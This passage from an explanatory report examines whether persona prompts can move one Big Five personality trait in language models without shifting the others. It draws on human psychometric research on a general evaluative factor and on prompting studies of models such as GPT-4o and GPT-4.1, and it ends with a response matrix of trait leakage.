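# Can persona prompts move a language model's personality traits one at a time?

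## Personality traits, persona prompts and the idea of one evaluative factor

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Psychologists usually measure traits by asking people to rate how well short statements describe them. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and try to change the scores with persona prompts, which tell the model what sort of person to be. A prompt that names one trait may shift others as well. The pattern of those shifts is evidence about whether a model's expression of personality has several separable parts or varies mostly along a single scale from good to bad.

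### The traits and their questionnaires

Most of this work uses the Big Five, the traits of the most widely used model of human personality. The sample items below belong to the BFI-10, a ten-item short form of the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and appear in *Civic Engagement and Personality*, a study of people's civic participation. The facets, or narrower components, follow the list that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) give in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*

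| Trait | Some of its facets | Sample item: "I see myself as someone who..." | Favourable pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | warmth, assertiveness, excitement seeking | "is outgoing, sociable" | high |
| Agreeableness | trust, altruism, modesty | "generally trusts others" | high |
| Conscientiousness | order, dutifulness, self-discipline | "does a thorough job" | high |
| Neuroticism | anxiety, depression, vulnerability | "gets nervous easily" | low |
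| Openness | fantasy, aesthetics, ideas | "has an active imagination" | high |

The favourable pole of a trait is the end that people judge better. Most Big Five questionnaires are evaluative in practice, as Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, even though psychologists meant the five traits to be neutral descriptions. People prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four.

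The dark triad is a set of three socially aversive traits, and a low score is the favourable one on all three. Machiavellianism covers a cynical view of the world, a lack of morality and strategic manipulation. Narcissism covers grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and a sense of superiority. Psychopathy covers impulsivity, thrill-seeking, low empathy and low anxiety. The low anxiety complicates any simple good-versus-bad scheme, because it is also the favourable end of neuroticism. The Short Dark Triad (SD-3), a common questionnaire with 27 statements, measures all three traits.

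The respondent rates each statement, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement with some statements counts against the trait, as agreeing that one is quiet does for extraversion. For those statements, the scorer replaces an answer x with 6 − x, and then averages all the items for the trait. Someone who rates "outgoing" 4 and "quiet" 2 scores 4 for extraversion, because the 2 becomes a 4 before averaging.

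### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built each prompt from an opening, a questionnaire item and a closing that lists the permitted answers. The opening tells the model to respond in a way that matches a short description of a person. In one example, the person loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The model then has to rate the statement "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 to 5.

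Instead of having the model write its answer freely, the researchers computed how probable it made each permitted continuation ("1", "2" and so on) and ranked these to find its choice. They put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They ran the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, 1,250 times each, varying the wording and rotating through 50 descriptions. This was necessary because a correlation between traits needs many respondents who differ from one another, and one model asked the same thing in the same way amounts to roughly one respondent.

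Salecha and colleagues instead had models rate up to 20 items at a time by writing a number for each. Lee and colleagues distrust self-rating altogether, because a model that rates itself sociable may not give sociable advice, and because several models they tested declined to answer around half of the items from human questionnaires when they could respond freely. Their test, TRAIT, has 8,000 everyday scenarios with four options each, two typical of a person high on the trait and two typical of a person low on it.

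A persona detail such as a taste for ravioli doesn't imply a particular level of any trait. The persona prompts most relevant to this report's question do specify one, such as "You are an assistant with high extraversion", which Lee and colleagues used to check that test scores move in the right direction. Extraversion is then the target trait, the other measured traits are off-target, and any change the prompt causes in them is leakage. Psychologists can't set a person's level of agreeableness and then change it, so they have had to argue about the structure of personality almost entirely from correlations.

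### Why one factor might lie behind many traits

When several measures all correlate, the simplest explanation is that a common factor affects them all. Charles Spearman argued this about intelligence in 1904, after finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Applied to personality, this means that a person's score on trait *i* equals λᵢF plus a part specific to that trait, where F is the common factor and λᵢ, the loading, is the strength of its effect on the trait. If all the quantities are in standard units and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two traits is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ.

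Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, in *The General Factor of Personality* (2010), pooled correlations among the Big Five from 212 samples totalling 144,117 people. Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues, in *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026), took their Big Five correlations from an earlier large meta-analysis, almost certainly this one, and added meta-analytic correlations for the dark traits. They used values corrected for unreliable measurement where available.

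| | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neur. | Mach. | Narc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | | | | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.29 | | | | | |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.26 | | | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.36 | | | |
| Machiavellianism | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.13 | | |
| Narcissism | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0.34 | |
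| Psychopathy | −0.03 | −0.24 | 0.01 | −0.47 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

If neuroticism is reverse-scored, so that a high score means emotional stability, all ten correlations among the Big Five are positive, with an average of 0.31. The pattern is consistent but modest. Even the two most strongly correlated traits, at 0.43, share about 18% of their variance, and openness and neuroticism share about 3%.

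The size of the correlations between traits also depends on the instrument. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, the average correlation was 0.33 on the 44-item BFI and 0.10 on the ten-item form. Noise probably explains part of that drop. The BFI-10 has two items per trait, and in the civic-engagement sample the two agreeableness items correlated at only 0.03 with each other, so they could hardly have correlated well with anything else. In *Meta-analytic five-factor model personality intercorrelations*, Park, Wiernik and colleagues (2020) compared 44 meta-analytic tables of trait correlations and found that the main sources of disagreement were the inventory and whether people rated themselves or were rated by someone else.

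A single factor would have to produce correlations that satisfy the product rule, so positive correlations alone don't establish one. If one factor produced all the correlations among extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, then (extraversion with openness) × (conscientiousness with agreeableness) should equal (extraversion with conscientiousness) × (openness with agreeableness), because both equal the product of the four traits' loadings on that factor. In the table, the first product is 0.18 and the second is 0.06. The traits evidently form clusters. Psychologists call one cluster Stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and the other Plasticity (extraversion and openness), and most who believe in a general factor place it above these two.

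Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), in *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*, fitted competing models to the 2010 correlations, with a measure of resilience added. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and values above 0.90 usually count as good, the layered model scored 0.97, a model with a general factor acting directly on the five traits scored 0.93, and a model with five unrelated traits scored 0.54. Complete independence is therefore a poor description of people's traits. The strength of the general factor is much less certain, partly because five trait scores are very little data for estimating a hierarchy. Musek's chapter *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017) covers 21 datasets and estimates how much of the variance in the combined scores the factor accounts for. The estimates range from 0.33 to 0.76 assuming three intermediate factors, and from 0.07 to 0.67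 assuming two. For one dataset, changing only that assumption lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.07.

### A real disposition or a flattering self-portrait

Some psychologists, including Musek, Rushton and van der Linden, think the shared part is a real feature of people, which they call the general factor of personality. On this view, someone high on the factor really is calmer, kinder, more diligent, more outgoing and more curious than average. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) describes the factor as social effectiveness, which means knowing how to behave in ways that other people value, and doing so.

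Anusic and colleagues, and separately Bäckström and colleagues, proposed in 2009 that the factor is largely a product of the measurement. People who think highly of themselves or want to make a good impression will pick the flattering answer whether the item concerns tidiness or trust. This shifts all their trait scores towards the favourable pole, so the scores correlate across people even if the underlying traits do not. Anusic's group included this tendency in a statistical model as a "halo" factor.

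The best evidence for a real disposition comes from outcomes outside the questionnaire. Van der Linden and colleagues cite studies in which the general factor predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance, popularity among classmates, how many new customers sales staff brought in, and how often a person had been arrested. Flattering answers on a questionnaire seem unlikely to keep someone from being arrested. Their own meta-analysis, with 142 data sources, found a correlation of 0.85 between the general factor and trait emotional intelligence. That result is less decisive than the figure suggests, because trait emotional intelligence is also self-rated and the same flattery could affect it. The general factor's correlation with ability emotional intelligence, which researchers measure with a performance test, was 0.28.

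However, people with high general-factor scores also tend to endorse positively worded items of all kinds, and Bäckström's group found that the factor shrinks when researchers rewrite the items in more neutral language. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether researchers can remove an item's desirability without changing its content, and that a factor of social effectiveness would also shrink if they did. That's a fair reply, but it means the rewording result fits both accounts.

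Comparing raters is a better test. If people's opinions of themselves inflate their scores, their self-rated agreeableness will correlate with their self-rated conscientiousness, but much less with their conscientiousness as rated by friends. DeYoung made a similar comparison in 2006 using several methods of measurement, and Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) describes the result as strong evidence that evaluative bias contributes to the correlations. The blog belongs to Ulrich Schimmack, a co-author of the halo model, so it is not a neutral source. Still, the arrest records are consistent with bias contributing to the correlations. The shared part is most likely a mixture of bias and real differences in personality, in proportions that can't be determined from these studies.

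### The dark factor

In *The Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) proposed that all the unpleasant traits also share a common disposition, which they call D. They define it as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or even malevolently provoking harm to others. Moshagen and Hilbig add that people high in D regard the harm as justified in some way. The evidence came from questionnaires on nine traits, including the dark triad, sadism, spitefulness and egoism. The researchers fitted a model in which every item reflects both D and the specific trait it measures, and the data supported a single general factor. Zettler compares D to Spearman's intelligence factor in the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*.

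Critics mostly accept that there is a common core but dispute that it is new. Some equate it with low agreeableness, and others with low honesty-humility, a sixth trait that some models add to the Big Five. Honesty-humility shares up to 90% of its variance with the common part of the dark triad, according to some estimates. The evaluative reading could also apply here, since a respondent who is willing to admit to spite may simply be more willing to admit to everything else.

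The table of correlations suggests that D is not just the bottom half of the general factor of personality. Machiavellianism and psychopathy go with low agreeableness and, more weakly, low conscientiousness, but they are almost uncorrelated with extraversion and openness. Narcissism correlates at 0.49 with extraversion and 0.25 with openness, and narcissists report slightly less neuroticism than other people. Overall, they lean towards the favourable pole on four of the Big Five. These figures are for grandiose narcissism, the self-assured kind, and people who inflate their self-descriptions would produce much the same result. When Zadorozhny and colleagues looked for factors in a wider set of twelve measures, which included intelligence and creativity, the dark traits and low agreeableness formed a factor of their own. A single factor for all twelve fitted badly, at 0.47 on the index above.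 It fitted well only after the researchers allowed extra links between 33 pairs of measures, half of all possible pairs.

### From people to language models

Applied to language models, the claim is that one broad dimension from good to bad, called an evaluative factor, underlies the traits a model expresses. If so, changing one trait should change the others. For example, a prompt for low agreeableness would also lower conscientiousness and raise neuroticism and psychopathy, even though it mentions none of them.

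There is some reason to think a single evaluative factor could apply to a model trained on human writing. Dunkel and colleagues trace the general factor back to an early observation that words for personality differ in their shades of meaning, but their connotations largely line up from negative to positive. A model that learned about people from such words could have learned this pattern too. Salecha and colleagues found a shift consistent with one evaluative factor without using a trait prompt. When GPT-4 received twenty questionnaire items at once instead of one, its scores on all five traits moved towards their favourable poles, by 1.2 human standard deviations on average. They interpret this as a bias in answering that sets in when a model can tell it is taking a personality test. This interpretation matches the halo account, and it leaves open whether anything beyond the questionnaire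 answers changed.

Correlations between human traits can't show whether a model's traits can be moved one at a time. They describe which traits occur together across a population, and are weak evidence of how one person's conscientiousness would change if that person became less kind. With a model, a researcher can lower agreeableness by instruction and then measure the other seven traits.

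## What each hypothesis predicts when one trait is induced

A researcher can prompt a model to be very disagreeable, give it a full personality questionnaire, and then repeat the test with a prompt for high agreeableness. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives one row of a response matrix. The rows are the traits that the prompts induce, the columns are the traits that the questionnaire measures, and each cell holds a change in score. The diagonal cells show how far the target traits moved, and the other cells show leakage into other traits. Serapio-García and colleagues also presented their results as a grid, with plots for the target traits on the diagonal.

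The invented matrices below cover three traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Hypothesis | Induced trait (low to high) | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Agreeableness | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Conscientiousness | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| | Neuroticism | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Pure evaluative factor | Agreeableness | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| | Conscientiousness | +4 | +4 | −4 |
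| | Neuroticism | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| Mixture | Agreeableness | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| | Conscientiousness | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| | Neuroticism | −1 | −1 | +4 |

If the traits are fully independent, each prompt moves only the trait it targets. Under a pure evaluative factor, every prompt moves every trait equally far, but neuroticism moves in the opposite direction from the other two because low neuroticism is the favourable pole. Under the mixture, the target trait moves a lot and the others move a little, in the same directions as under the evaluative factor.

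The target trait moves by 4 points in all nine rows, so if a study reports only that trait, readers can't tell which of the three hypotheses is true, no matter how large the change was.

### A simple linear model

A short formula produces all three matrices and also covers prompts that set several traits at once. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published study.

Let sⱼ be the level that the prompt sets for trait j: −1 for low, +1 for high, and 0 if the prompt doesn't name the trait. Let vⱼ be the trait's favourable direction, which is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the rest of the Big Five. Let E be the average of v × s over the traits that the prompt does name. E is +1 if every instruction is favourable and −1 if every instruction is unfavourable. Then:

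score of trait j = 3 + αsⱼ + βvⱼE

Here α is the effect of the instruction about trait j, and β is the effect of how favourable the whole description is. The mixture in the table has α = 1.5 and β = 0.5. A prompt for high neuroticism is unfavourable, so E = −1. Neuroticism then scores 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5, and agreeableness, which the prompt doesn't name, scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A prompt for low neuroticism gives scores of 1 and 3.5. In general, changing the prompt from low to high on one trait moves that trait's score by 2α + 2β and each other trait's score by 2β, up or down.

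The predicted shifts change when a prompt sets all five traits. In a factorial design, the researcher runs all 32 combinations of high and low and compares the 16 prompts where the target trait is high with the 16 where it is low. The settings of the other four traits cancel out in that comparison, and each trait makes up a fifth of E. The target therefore moves by 2α + 2β/5, and each of the other traits by 2β/5.

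| Hypothesis | α | β | One trait named: target | One trait named: each other trait | All five set: target | All five set: each other trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixture | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Pure evaluative factor | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A pure evaluative factor predicts a swing of only 0.8 points in the factorial design. A mixed profile shows why. A prompt for high extraversion, high conscientiousness, low agreeableness, low neuroticism and low openness contains three favourable instructions and two unfavourable ones, so E = 0.2. With only the evaluative factor, the model would score slightly favourably on every trait, with 2.6 on neuroticism and 3.4 on the others. With full independence, it would score 5 on extraversion and conscientiousness and 1 on the other three.

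A factorial experiment is therefore informative even if the researchers publish only the target scores. Comparing only two prompts, one with every trait at its favourable pole and one with every trait at its unfavourable pole, would not be, because an evaluative factor alone would produce the full 4-point difference. Serapio-García and colleagues ran a single-trait experiment with 45 settings (five traits at nine levels) and a factorial experiment with all 32 combinations of high and low.

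The figure of 0.8 assumes that E is an average. If the majority decides instead, so that any description with three or more favourable instructions makes the model wholly favourable, the predicted swing is 1.5. No other rule gives an average swing across the five traits above 1.5, provided that all the scores rise and fall together and stay between 1 and 5. Observed swings of 3 points or more would therefore rule out a pure evaluative factor under any such rule.

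### Why leakage alone doesn't show an evaluative factor

Leakage could also come from the words in the prompt, because trait words overlap in meaning. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) had students rate themselves and people they knew on 57 scales between opposite adjectives. They also had judges rate how similar the adjectives were in meaning. The sociable-unsociable scale correlated with the warm-cold scale at 0.84 in the judgements of meaning, but at 0.31 in the ratings of actual people. If a language model builds a sociable character from what the word suggests, it could easily make the character much warmer than real sociable people are. That leakage from extraversion into agreeableness could be explained without an evaluative factor.

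A model that imitates people well also produces leakage. Extraversion and openness correlate at 0.43 in the human data, so people who score two standard deviations above the mean on extraversion average 0.86 standard deviations above it on openness. A model that gave an equally extraverted character that much openness would match the best prediction from extraversion alone.

The signs of the off-target changes are more informative than the fact that they occur. A Big Five response matrix has 20 off-diagonal cells, and an evaluative factor fixes the sign of every one. Making any trait more favourable should raise extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness and lower neuroticism. Salecha and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4 when it answered many items at once. Its scores rose by between 0.73 and 0.96 points on the first four traits and fell by 0.85 on neuroticism. Nobody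 had prompted for a trait, so this looks like a change in E with every s at zero in the formula.

Overlap in meaning can produce effects that don't match these signs. In Peabody and Goldberg's averaged results, the scale from cautious to rash has a loading of 0.68 on conscientiousness and −0.33 on a factor close to extraversion. A prompt that uses "cautious" to raise conscientiousness should therefore make the character less extraverted, whereas an evaluative factor would make it more extraverted. A drop in extraversion would be leakage that counts against a pure evaluative factor. Unequal effects are less of a problem for that hypothesis, since some traits could have higher loadings than others, but this can't explain a reversed sign.

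Matching signs are harder to interpret, because all ten human correlations among the Big Five have the signs that an evaluative factor predicts. A model that faithfully imitated people would therefore produce the same signs. Adding the dark triad helps separate the two explanations, because narcissism is undesirable but narcissistic people tend to be extraverted. If a prompt for high extraversion lowers narcissism, that suggests evaluation, while a rise suggests imitation of people.

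Stronger prompts will probably also produce more evaluative leakage than mild ones, even in the same model. Experiments that compare the lowest possible level of a trait with the highest mix very pleasant characters with very unpleasant ones, and a similar mix raised correlations in Peabody and Goldberg's data. Their students each described one person they liked and one they didn't. Among 14 scales for warmth, kindness and similar qualities, the average correlation was 0.29 within the liked and disliked groups and 0.59 when the researchers pooled them. The pooled sample varied more in how good or bad people seemed, so the evaluative content of the scales had a larger effect on the correlations.

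### Crossing description with evaluation

The basic difficulty is that a trait word usually describes someone and judges them at the same time. "Kind" says what a person does and also that it is good. Dean Peabody, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, worked out a way to separate the two in 1967 and extended it in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984). He looked for sets of words where the description and the judgement come apart. Tremmel and Wahl (2023), in *Gender stereotypes in leadership*, explain the method with words about money:

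| | Spends little | Spends a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | thrifty | generous |
| Unfavourable | stingy | extravagant |

The method uses two rating scales, one from extravagant to thrifty and one from stingy to generous, both running from −3 at the unfavourable end to +3 at the favourable end. If a rater gives someone +2 on the first scale and −1 on the second, the average, +0.5, is the evaluative part, because approval raises both ratings. Half the difference, +1.5, is the descriptive part, because spending little raises the first rating and lowers the second. The rater thinks this person is careful with money and mildly approves. Tremmel and Wahl used 32 adjective pairs this way to find out how people evaluate male and female leaders without asking them directly.

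The same four words provide a clean test of a persona prompt. We can tell a model that it is thrifty and then measure how far it endorses each word. In this test, α stands for the effect of description and β for the effect of evaluation.

| Word measured after a "thrifty" prompt | Descriptive effect | Evaluative effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrifty | up | up | α + β |
| stingy | up | down | α − β |
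| generous | down | up | β − α |
| extravagant | down | down | −α − β |

The "stingy" and "generous" rows show whether evaluation or description has the stronger effect. Evaluation does if the thrifty character becomes more generous, and description does if it becomes stingier. Ordinary Big Five prompts rarely allow this comparison, because the two ends of a trait like agreeableness differ in both description and evaluation.

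In human ratings, the correlation between two traits depends mostly on what they describe, rather than on how favorable they are. Peabody and Goldberg rotated their three largest factors so that one measured general evaluation and the other two were purely descriptive. One descriptive dimension runs from loose to tight, or roughly from impulsive to controlled. The stingy–generous scale loads 0.39 on evaluation and −0.46 on tightness, while the extravagant–thrifty scale loads 0.18 and 0.53. Multiplying the two scales' loadings on each of the three dimensions and adding the products gives a correlation of about −0.14. Generous people are therefore seen as slightly less thrifty, even though both words are compliments.

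Money may be an unusually favourable case for this argument, because Peabody's original selection left out adjectives whose description and evaluation he couldn't separate, as *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* notes. From wider evidence, *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception* (1970) concludes that descriptive and evaluative relations are comparably important to the way many traits vary together. If language models learned about traits from human judgements like these, a mixture of the two is the most plausible starting guess.

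Rewording the questionnaire is another way to separate description from evaluation. Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, replaced "Like order" with "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", and "Avoid contact with others" with "Feel at ease even with being alone". Raters found the new items closer to neutral. The correlation between how desirable people rated an item and how closely it was tied to the evaluative factor was 0.72 for the standard items and 0.09 for the reworded ones.

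A researcher could give a model the same persona prompt with both versions of the questionnaire. The neutral items should reduce leakage that comes from evaluation but leave most of the leakage that comes from description. Van der Linden and colleagues' doubt about rewording applies here too, since someone who is *only* pleased by systematic order is more rigid than someone who likes order. Peabody's crossed adjectives avoid that problem.

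### Item echo

Unlike the leakage discussed so far, which can be mistaken for an evaluative factor, item echo makes traits look more separate than they are. It occurs when the questionnaire repeats adjectives from the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues built their trait prompts from 104 adjectives, including "talkative" for high extraversion, and a BFI item is whether the model sees itself as "someone who is talkative". A model just told it is extremely talkative can answer this correctly without any grasp of extraversion.

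They scored their trait prompts on the other questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, so this exact match doesn't arise in that experiment, but near matches can. For example, their adjectives for high agreeableness include "cooperative", and one of the statements they gave to models is "I value cooperation over competition".

Echo inflates the diagonal of the response matrix. If four items on a ten-item scale repeat the prompt and go from 1 to 5 while the other six don't move, the trait score rises by 1.6 points, entirely from questions the prompt had already answered. The other trait scores don't change because the prompt didn't supply answers to their items. In the linear model this appears as a large α and no β, which is also the result expected if the traits are separate. Echo can also produce leakage if an adjective in the prompt appears in the scale for a different trait.

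To control for echo, researchers can separately score the items that share no words or near-synonyms with the prompt. If the target trait moves about as much on those items as on the rest, echo can't be the main explanation. Researchers can also describe the character through actions instead of adjectives, or measure the result without self-description, using, for example, the everyday scenarios in Lee and colleagues' TRAIT test.

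### From separate induction to "no single factor"

Suppose an experiment does find large changes on the diagonal and little else. The argument from there to the conclusion that no single factor governs the traits goes as follows:

1. If a single evaluative factor governs the traits that a model expresses, no prompt can move one trait a long way without moving the others in the matching direction.
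2. Some prompts do move one trait a long way while the others stay roughly where they were, or move in directions that the factor doesn't predict.
3. The questionnaire scores reflect the traits that the model expresses, and not just repetition of the prompt.
4. Therefore, a single evaluative factor doesn't govern the traits that the model expresses.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise can be tested by experiment, and item echo casts doubt on the third. The first premise needs more argument because it depends on what "governs" means. If it means that only the factor can change a trait score (α = 0), the premise is true almost by definition, but hardly anyone holds that view about people. The general factor of personality concerns how traits vary together across people, and it could exist even if a trait can move alone on request.

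People can do this. In *Faking personality profiles on a standard personality inventory*, Krahé (1989) gave 72 German students a story about a young person who has to take a personality test for a careers counsellor. One group had to answer as a young man who wanted to look very committed to helping others, so that the counsellor would recommend social work. Another group had to make him look uncommitted. Two more groups did the same for high and low achievement orientation, with a young woman who either wanted or didn't want a business career. Krahé told all four groups to answer unrelated questions honestly.

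The test had twelve scales, with scores from 1 to 9. Subtracting the average of each "low" group from that of the matching "high" group gives a human response matrix, and these are seven of its columns:

| Measured scale | Faking social orientation | Faking achievement orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Social orientation | +6.2 | −0.5 (n.s.) |
| Achievement orientation | −0.9 | +6.7 |
| Aggressiveness | −4.0 | +0.4 (n.s.) |
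| Extraversion | +0.4 (n.s.) | +3.2 |
| Inhibition | −1.8 | −3.3 |
| Strain | −2.4 | −2.7 |
| Emotionality | −1.8 | −3.2 |

(The scales run down the side here to save space, and "n.s." marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

The trait the students were trying to fake clearly changed the most. Some other scales changed too, depending on the target: someone who wants to look caring plays down aggression but leaves extraversion alone, while someone who wants to look ambitious changes extraversion but not aggression. Emotionality and strain fell in both cases, as an evaluative factor would predict. Achievement orientation fell slightly when students faked high social orientation, although it should have risen if both traits are favourable. This result is weak evidence, because the story for low social orientation also gave the young man excellent grades in computer science,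 which could have raised the achievement answers in that group.

Krahé also calculated how the twelve scales correlated with one another within each group of 18, and compared each group's pattern with that of the 2,035 people whose scores set the test's norms. The rank correlations between the group patterns and the norm pattern were between 0.60 and 0.70. The individual correlations are noisy in groups this small, but the overall resemblance is hard to dismiss. People who had just shown that they could change one trait on request still produced much of the usual covariation among the scales.

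Being able to separate traits doesn't mean doing so by default, as McGee and McGee (2023) show in *Whoever You Want Me to Be*. They had 474 Canadian students take a Big Five test for a flat fee, then take it again with a $25 bonus for whoever best suited a job advertisement. Nobody told the students to fake. All five traits moved in the socially desirable direction, whether the advertisement asked for an extravert, an introvert or neither. Even the students applying for the introvert's job described themselves as somewhat more extraverted than before, although the increase was smaller than in the other groups. The incentive to look good apparently affected their answers more than the personality the advertisement asked for.

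Applied to language models, the objection is that a persona experiment resembles Krahé's study because it shows what a model can do when a prompt tells it which trait to change. GPT-4's answers shifted when it was given twenty questions at a time, which suggests that a model's answers can still follow an evaluative pattern when no prompt names a trait. Someone who believes in the evaluative factor can accept a perfectly diagonal response matrix and say that it describes the model's acting ability.

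This is a good objection to the fourth step as written, but it also weakens the claim it defends. If a sentence of instruction is enough to override the factor, the factor constrains the model much less than "governs" suggests. It would be a default that applies when the prompt leaves a trait open, so we could not infer from a prompt making a model rude that the model is also careless.

The comparison with people is also imperfect. Krahé's students kept their own personalities while they filled in the form, so their faked scores show what they know about personality but very little about how they behave. A persona prompt can last a whole conversation, and the user may only ever see the character it creates. What the model can do on instruction then matters in its own right, provided that the induced trait appears in what the model writes and does as well as in its questionnaire answers.

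## Setting Big Five traits at nine levels, singly and in combination

Serapio-García and colleagues tested both designs compared above, one trait per prompt and all five at once, on twelve language models. They posted a preprint in 2023, later expanded it to include newer models, and published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The figures here come from the preprint and are all questionnaire scores. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Gregory Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on any questionnaire and still behave aggressively under the same prompts.

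### How the prompts set a level

The researchers started from 70 adjectives that Goldberg had found to mark the high and low ends of the Big Five traits. Their questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, divides each trait into six facets, and a psychometrician wrote more adjectives for any facet the list missed. The final list had 104 adjectives in 52 opposite pairs, from nine pairs for extraversion to twelve for openness.

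The prompts are therefore organized around the same facets as the questionnaire. For example, "lazy" and "hardworking" represent the achievement-striving facet of conscientiousness, which the IPIP-NEO also has items on. This match is looser than item echo, but it probably helps the target trait move a long way.

A qualifier in front of each adjective sets the level. Level 1 puts "extremely" before the adjectives for the low end, level 2 uses "very", level 3 has no qualifier and level 4 has "a bit". Level 5 describes the person as neither one thing nor the other. Levels 6 to 9 then climb from "a bit" to "extremely" with the adjectives for the high end. This is a prompt for slightly low extraversion (level 4):

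| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening | "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description" |
| Biography (one of 50) | "I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling." |
| Trait level | "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent, a bit timid", and three more adjectives in the same form |
| Item (one of 300) | "I value cooperation over competition" |
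| Answer scale | "rate how accurately this describes you on a scale from 1 to 5" |

Each prompt contains one item, so a complete questionnaire takes 300 prompts. In this example, the description is about extraversion and the item is about agreeableness, so the answer counts toward an off-target score.

### One trait at a time

Five traits at nine levels make 45 profiles. Combining these with the 50 biographies gave 2,250 completed questionnaires per model, or 675,000 answers. For each trait, the researchers compared the median score at level 1 with the median at level 9. The two medians can differ by at most 4 points.

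| Induced trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | GPT-4o | Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.91 | 3.88 | 3.57 | 0.78 |
| Agreeableness | 3.46 | 3.59 | 3.38 | 0.94 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.88 | 3.62 | 3.13 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 3.62 | 3.33 | 2.93 | 0.69 |
| Openness | 3.48 | 3.30 | 2.75 | 0.63 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.78 |

Flan-PaLM is a Google model trained to follow instructions, and the number after its name is its size in billions of parameters. Flan-PaLMChilla is a version with a different balance between model size and training data. All twelve models are old by 2026 standards. The newest, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, came out in 2024, and several generations have followed.

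In the larger models, the prompts moved the target trait across most of the scale. GPT-4o's extraversion went from 1.02 to 4.90. The scores of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, hardly changed, although its extraversion scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the prompted levels. A rank correlation shows only that the scores came out in roughly the right order, not how far they moved, so reporting it alone would make this model look much easier to control than it is.

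### What happened to the traits the prompt didn't name

The preprint's evidence on leakage is a grid of plots for one model, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, and a few sentences about the plots. When the prompts targeted other traits, the median openness score stayed near 3.00, and extraversion and agreeableness were similarly stable. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved the most, though less than when the prompts targeted them. The preprint has no table of off-target scores for any model, but Serapio-García and colleagues have put the recorded test sessions in a public repository, so anyone could compute a full response matrix.

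A score near 3.00 on an unmentioned trait is evidence against a pure evaluative factor, which would have raised and lowered openness along with the other traits. But it doesn't show that the model maintained a definite level of openness. A model can score 3 by always choosing the middle answer, or by agreeing equally with statements that count for the trait and against it. Flan-PaLMChilla may not have inferred anything about how imaginative a person is from a prompt describing that person as lazy.

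Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, published the kind of figures that the original lacks. Fitz and Romero also worked on the first study. They used the same adjectives and questionnaire on five newer models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Llama 3. Their prompts had no biographies and set each trait to extremely low, neutral or extremely high. They report each score as a change from the unprompted model, divided by the 4-point range of the scale. Converting these figures back into points and subtracting the "low" result from the "high" one gives the following matrix for GPT-4.1:

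| Induced trait (low to high) | Extra. | Agree. | Consc. | Neur. | Open. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | **+4.0** | +0.3 | +1.2 | −2.1 | +2.7 |
| Agreeableness | +0.9 | **+3.9** | +1.9 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | +1.0 | **+3.9** | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 | **+3.7** | −0.8 |
| Openness | +1.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 | **+3.8** |

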